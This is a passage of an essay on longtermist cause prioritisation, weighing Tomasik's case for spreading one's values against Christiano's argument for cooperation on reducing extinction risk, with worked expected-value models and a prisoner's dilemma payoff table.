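Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, worries about beings in the position of those animals. His *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022) concludes that the expected value of human expansion is not highly positive. In 2018, writing as Jacy Reese, he had put the expected value of the far future close to zero. He put the chance that moral concern will fail to reach all sentient beings at roughly 5–30%, an estimate he called very intuitive. He expected elephants to do well but feared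 for small or strange minds, such as an asteroid-mining program with no face to show distress.

Powerful beings might use such minds for labour, entertainment, experiments or threats, and their suffering could be useful if punishment motivates better than reward. Anthis is only partly reassured by the argument that efficient technology will make suffering unnecessary, because people seem to enjoy having power over beings that can feel.

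He also noticed that Christiano seems to discuss only how much positive value altruism and self-interest create. A future "ten times worse" than the ideal is still better than nothing, so the phrase can't describe a future that is worse than nothing. Suppose the future is worth 0.1 of Christiano's ideal before counting suffering, a share *s* of resources goes to making beings suffer, and each unit spent this way does *c* times as much harm as a unit put to its best use does good. The future is then worth about 0.1 − *cs*. If *c* is 10, suffering that takes up 1% of resources cancels all the good.

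If that suffering occurs only in futures where moral concern fails to spread, and the chance of failure is 30%, the expected value is zero when *cs* is one third. With *c* at 10, that is about 3% of resources, and it rises to 20% if the chance of failure is only 5%. Anthis thinks a given amount of energy could produce far more suffering than happiness, but nobody has evidence for any particular *c*. These numbers allow his conclusion that the expected value is near zero, but they also allow a value not far below Christiano's.

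### Facts and values

Many of these disagreements would end if everyone had a complete and accurate description of the future, including what every mind in it experiences. They would know whether people reflected, whether owners of galaxies pooled their resources, whether anyone carried out threats, and whether the asteroid miners suffered. Anthis says he largely agrees with optimists about how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering, so most of his disagreement with them is about facts.

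The description wouldn't settle other disagreements, such as whether a second happy galaxy is worth as much as the first, or whether a value deserves less weight because it came from an accident of upbringing. It also wouldn't settle which standard to use. Christiano judges the future by his own values, while Moorhouse and MacAskill want to know how good it would be on the correct moral view, if there is one.

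The factor of ten depends partly on how far other people's values are from Christiano's, which is a question of fact, and partly on how much is lost because of that difference, which depends on how particular he is about what counts as a good life. Someone with a narrower idea of happiness could accept all his observations about people and still estimate a thousandfold loss.

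## Should altruists try to spread their own values?

Anyone who expects the future to be worth only a tenth of what it could be has reason to try to spread their own values. Brian Tomasik, a writer mainly concerned with reducing suffering, made that case in April 2013 in *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk*, on his website Reducing Suffering. Christiano replied two months later with *Against moral advocacy*.

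### Tomasik's model

Tomasik's main example is a group of utilitarians who want to fill the universe with utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people find this pointless or even repellent. Tomasik isn't promoting it himself, and he has mixed feelings about preventing extinction because he thinks space colonisation could create astronomical amounts of suffering.

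Let *N* be the number of people competing to shape the future, *U* the number who want utilitronium, and *P* the chance that humans colonise space. To the utilitarians, a universe of utilitronium is worth 1, an empty universe 0, and a universe shaped by everyone else *E*. If each person has an equal share of influence and *U* is much smaller than *N*, a future with space colonisation is worth about *U*/*N* + *E*. Extinction work that raises *P* by a fraction *X* of its current value is then worth

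*X* · *P* · (*U*/*N* + *E*),

and advocacy that increases *U* by a fraction *Y* is worth

*Y* · *P* · *U*/*N*.

Dividing the value of extinction work by the value of advocacy gives (*X*/*Y*) · (1 + *E*/(*U*/*N*)). Tomasik tries *U*/*N* = 0.00001 and *E* = 0.0001, which makes the ratio 11*X*/*Y*. He thinks a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to achieve an *X* of 0.1%. If the same money increased the number of supporters by 1%, the ratio would be 1.1, slightly favouring extinction work. If it increased them by 10%, the ratio would be 0.11, making advocacy nine times as good. He finds both increases plausible.

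Each convert adds about *P*/*N* to the value of the future, whether the group has five thousand members or fifty million. Small groups should favour advocacy only because extinction work is worth less to them, since the future it protects will contain little of what they want. If 500 million people are competing, a group of 5,000 needs more than 55 converts for advocacy to beat extinction work, while a group of 50 million needs about 50,000.

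The result is even more sensitive to *E*, which would be 0.1 on Christiano's factor-of-ten estimate. With the other numbers unchanged, the group of 5,000 would need about 50,000 converts instead of 55. Someone who thinks other people's plans are moderately good can therefore accept Tomasik's formula but reject his conclusion.

Tomasik also notes that *U*/*N* is the fraction of supporters in the far future, so winning converts matters only to the extent that the change lasts. He thinks drift or Darwinian forces will very likely erase any given set of values, but he sees some chance that a single dominant agency will lock in values within a few centuries.

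### When everyone reasons this way

The model isn't specific to happiness. Tomasik applies it to people who want more knowledge, more complexity, more cheesecake, or vast numbers of tiny simulated minds that regard Jesus as their saviour. If every group followed his advice, they would all campaign for their own values and neglect extinction risk.

Tomasik anticipated this objection but didn't find it very convincing. He thought that even if all effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can) suddenly stopped working to prevent extinction, the total risk would hardly change, because most people would still want themselves and their grandchildren to survive. If nine friends with other values copied an advocate's decision, the loss of extinction work would be ten times as large, but advocacy might be ten or a hundred times as effective.

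Christiano took the objection more seriously. The advocacy he considered included attempts to make people care more about animals, God, other people or ancestors. In a passage that *Considerations for growing the pie* (2026) quotes, he observes that people with different values can each use their resources to enlarge the pie or their own share, but that all of them would much prefer a world in which everyone enlarged the pie.

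An invented example with two equal groups shows why they might not get that world. In it, humanity starts with an 80% chance of survival, and each group that works on survival adds two percentage points. If both groups make the same choice, each gets half the influence over the future. If only one campaigns for its values, it gets 60%. A group's payoff is its share of influence multiplied by the chance of survival.

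| | B works on survival | B campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| **A works on survival** | A 0.42, B 0.42 | A 0.328, B 0.492 |
| **A campaigns** | A 0.492, B 0.328 | A 0.40, B 0.40 |

*Payoffs to groups A and B*

Groups A and B each do better by campaigning, whatever the other does. Both therefore campaign and get 0.40 each, although they would have got 0.42 each if neither had campaigned. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if neither had.

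Christiano says he would often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma "without a realistic hope of reciprocation". He imagines playing against a perfect copy of himself, created a few seconds ago. The copy would almost certainly make the same choice, so with the payoffs above he would effectively be choosing between 0.42 and 0.40. He then asks how long the copy would have to live independently before he stopped cooperating. He thinks similar reasoning applies to groups of people, perhaps even more strongly.

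How alike would the groups have to be? Suppose each believes that the other will make the same choice with probability *q*. Working on survival is better if

0.42*q* + 0.328(1 − *q*) > 0.40*q* + 0.492(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be above 89%. That is a lot to expect of groups that disagree about what matters, and it supports Tomasik's view that his choices are too weakly correlated with other people's to bring about general cooperation. But the threshold depends on how much survival work achieves. If humanity had a 60% chance of survival without either group's help, and each group could add twelve points, *q* would only have to be above 55%.

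Christiano's practical reason for cooperating doesn't require any unusual decision theory. He is glad to work on a cause that most people think is good, because much of what altruists can achieve depends on support from the rest of the world. In the original example, a lone campaigner would lose its whole advantage if the resentment it caused reduced its influence by 15%. Altruists are usually a small minority, so they need to avoid making many enemies.

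Cooperating can also expose a group to exploitation. A commenter on *Considerations for growing the pie* says the greatest winners in real life convince everyone else to grow the pie while they work on getting as much of it as possible. The commenter suggests rules to prevent this, such as free software licences that stop a project's leader from shutting out the people who built it. The post itself accepts that altruists may need to spend some resources on claiming their share.

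### Persuasion that people welcome

Tomasik partly retracted his argument. In a note at the top of his essay, he disagrees with it "insofar as it encourages defection on multi-agent prisoner's dilemmas", and says he at first resisted Christiano's arguments but came to find the strategic value of compromise more persuasive. He now considers purely self-promotional advocacy wasteful, but still defends using arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about, which he thinks they should welcome.

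Six weeks after Christiano's essay, Tomasik (2013) illustrated this distinction in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* with an activist who opposes the death penalty. If she uses evidence and clear reasoning, even people who supported the death penalty may be glad she changed their minds. But using deceptive images, ominous music and smears merely shifts influence from one side to the other.

Two opposing lobbies that use such methods would both gain by spending less on them. Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities on opposite sides of gun control or abortion should "cancel" some of their funds and give the money to a cause they both support. *Moral Trade* describes two coworkers who each plan to give $1,000, one to a gun rights charity and the other to a gun control charity, until an onlooker tells them they are fighting a zero-sum battle. Tomasik hadn't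 heard of any organisation that cancelled donations this way. He suggests that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or that the less effective side may not want to admit it by accepting a worse exchange rate.

People who don't want to be persuaded at all are a harder case. Tomasik imagines a farmer named Joe who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Even a sound argument would technically harm Joe by his present values. Tomasik replies that opponents of slavery have far more power over the future, so any compromise would give Joe almost nothing. He accepts that compromises depend on power, but his answer is uncomfortable because the same rule would give abolitionists almost nothing in a society run by slaveholders.

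Bargains also leave out beings with no power. Dickens (2015), in *On values spreading*, points out that chickens have an interest in avoiding torture but don't try to spread their values, so nobody can bargain with them. Advocates for animals may be competing with other people, but they also speak for beings that a bargain between the two sides would ignore.

In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann (2017) takes Christiano's objection to be that other groups will respond by spreading opposing values, leaving no net change. He replies that altruistic values rarely provoke this. Many people disagree that animals matter, but they don't start a movement for the precise opposite, and nobody wants to minimise total welfare.

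That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a campaign can harm another group without provoking a response. In the two-group example, a group that keeps working on survival drops from 0.42 to 0.328 when its rival campaigns. Baumann also goes too far in saying that even pure promotion of one's values is positive-sum unless the two sets of values are completely opposite. If each group thinks the other's plans are a tenth as good as its own, then when 10% of all resources move from A to B, A loses 9% of its ideal future and B gains 9% of its own. Partial agreement makes the losses smaller, but the contest is still zero-sum.

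Baumann makes a stronger case when he says that advocacy is particularly unlikely to harm other altruists if the alternative is egoism. Suppose B wins over egoists who control 10% of resources and would have created nothing that either A or B values. B then gains 10% of its ideal future, and A gains 1%. The egoists' original aims suffer, though perhaps not much if those aims were easy to satisfy. This supports spreading altruism in general, but not recruiting people who already have a different idea of the good.

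### Would the change last?

In 2014 Dickens gave his entire donations budget to The Humane League, an animal charity, and generally agreed that spreading values was the most important way to help. By September 2015 he had come to favour reducing extinction risk, in which he included any collapse that would rule out a very good future. He found no obvious flaw in Tomasik's mathematics but thought its inputs came from intuition. He was also unsure of his own values, because even if he had reflected more carefully than 99.9% of people, about 7 million others had reflected as carefully, and many of them disagreed with him.

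Dickens quotes Christiano's estimate that persuading another 10% of the world to share his values would increase the value of the future by less than 1% through its effect on far-future values. Dickens reads this as a tenfold discount, which would be right if persuading 10% of the world would otherwise make the future 10% better.

Christiano's factor of ten implies a much larger discount. Suppose that the future is worth 0.1 of his ideal, that value is proportional to resources, and that the converts control a tenth of all resources and keep their new values forever. The value produced with their resources would rise from 0.01 to 0.1, which would raise the total from 0.1 to 0.19, a gain of 90%. The discount would have to remove about 99% of that gain to bring it below 1%. If Christiano meant 1% of the best possible future, the discount would still have to remove almost 90% of the gain.

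Three discounts could combine to produce this. Some converts would drift back to their old values, and others would have adopted the new ones anyway after enough reflection. Christiano also gives some weight to the values the converts abandoned, because of his views on contingency and reciprocity. If the three discounts were equal, each would have to shrink the effect to about 22% of its previous size. This is possible, but nobody has measured any of them.

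Selection for patience is another reason to expect the effect of advocacy to fade. If patient altruists' wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, advocacy that raises their starting share of wealth from 1% to 11% lets them reach any larger share about 125 years sooner than they otherwise would.

| Starting share | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |
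| 11% | 48% | 99.96% |

*Patient altruists' share of wealth, with no value drift*

Advocacy makes almost no difference to the final share if this process runs uninterrupted for 500 years, but an enormous difference if values become locked in after 100 years. In a later post on Rational Altruist, *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano suggested that who owns what soon after human-level AI arrives could matter for a very long time. If so, the same is probably true of the owners' values, and the estimate of less than 1% looks too low for advocacy that succeeds before AI arrives.

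The estimate also leaves out what converts do in the meantime. Baumann argues that people won over today could help shape advanced AI or other pivotal events in the coming decades, even if the distribution of values later reverts. He suggests influencing the values of the people who develop new technology. Dickens generally prefers work on preventing extinction, but he thinks persuading AI researchers to care about animals might be the most effective thing anyone could do.

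### Where to put the effort

Like Christiano, Dickens prioritizes preventing disasters over promoting values. He thinks values are already improving and that the danger of collapse, which he puts at perhaps 20% in the next hundred years, is more urgent. Preventing collapse would also give people more time to work out which values are right, so he sees it as a hedge against being wrong about his own.

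Dickens considered extinction much more likely than a lock-in of bad values that leaves humanity alive. A commenter objected that if extinction had a 20% chance and human-level AI arrived within the century, most of the remaining 80% would probably involve AI systems that favour particular values or give most of the power to particular groups. Dickens replied that he had not thought of this in many hours of considering the subject, and that it made him less sure of his ability to reason about the far future.

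MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) concentrates on improving the futures in which humanity survives. The potential gain is large. With Dickens's 20% chance of collapse and Christiano's estimate that a surviving future would be worth 0.1 of the ideal, the expected value is 0.08. Eliminating the risk of collapse would raise it to 0.10, while making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 0.80. The second gain is 36 times as large, so closing 1% of the gap between surviving futures and the ideal would be worth as much as eliminating 36% of the risk.

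This arithmetic doesn't show how hard either task is, and people with different values will disagree about which changes count as closing the gap. But improving the future doesn't have to mean promoting one's own values. In a 2013 forum thread about Tomasik's essay, *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, the commenter Arepo had already suggested broadening the category to include anything that makes life better if humanity survives. *Considerations for growing the pie* lists several projects that people with different values could support, including preventing a human takeover, protecting deliberation and solving coordination problems.

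Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against prioritizing existential risk reduction over everything else. That priority makes most sense if almost every future is either close to the best possible or close to worthless. Forethought argues that many outcomes in between are possible, because different groups may divide the future's resources. It also argues that some other work could have lasting effects, because values and institutions could become locked in this century.

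Early lock-in would strengthen the case for speeding up the spread of altruism, a kind of advocacy that fits Christiano's reasoning. The 125 years in the example matter little if selection has unlimited time, but they could decide the outcome if it has only a century. Advocates of altruism in general would also gain less at one another's expense than advocates of rival moral views.

Like altruists, AI systems could either promote particular values or help people examine their own. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill favours giving AI systems prosocial drives and training them to help users reflect, rather than having them promote a particular moral view. People with rival values could agree to this more easily than to an AI that campaigned for one side. This approach would help an altruist like Christiano much more if reflection brought people closer to his values than if they still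 disagreed after reflecting carefully.
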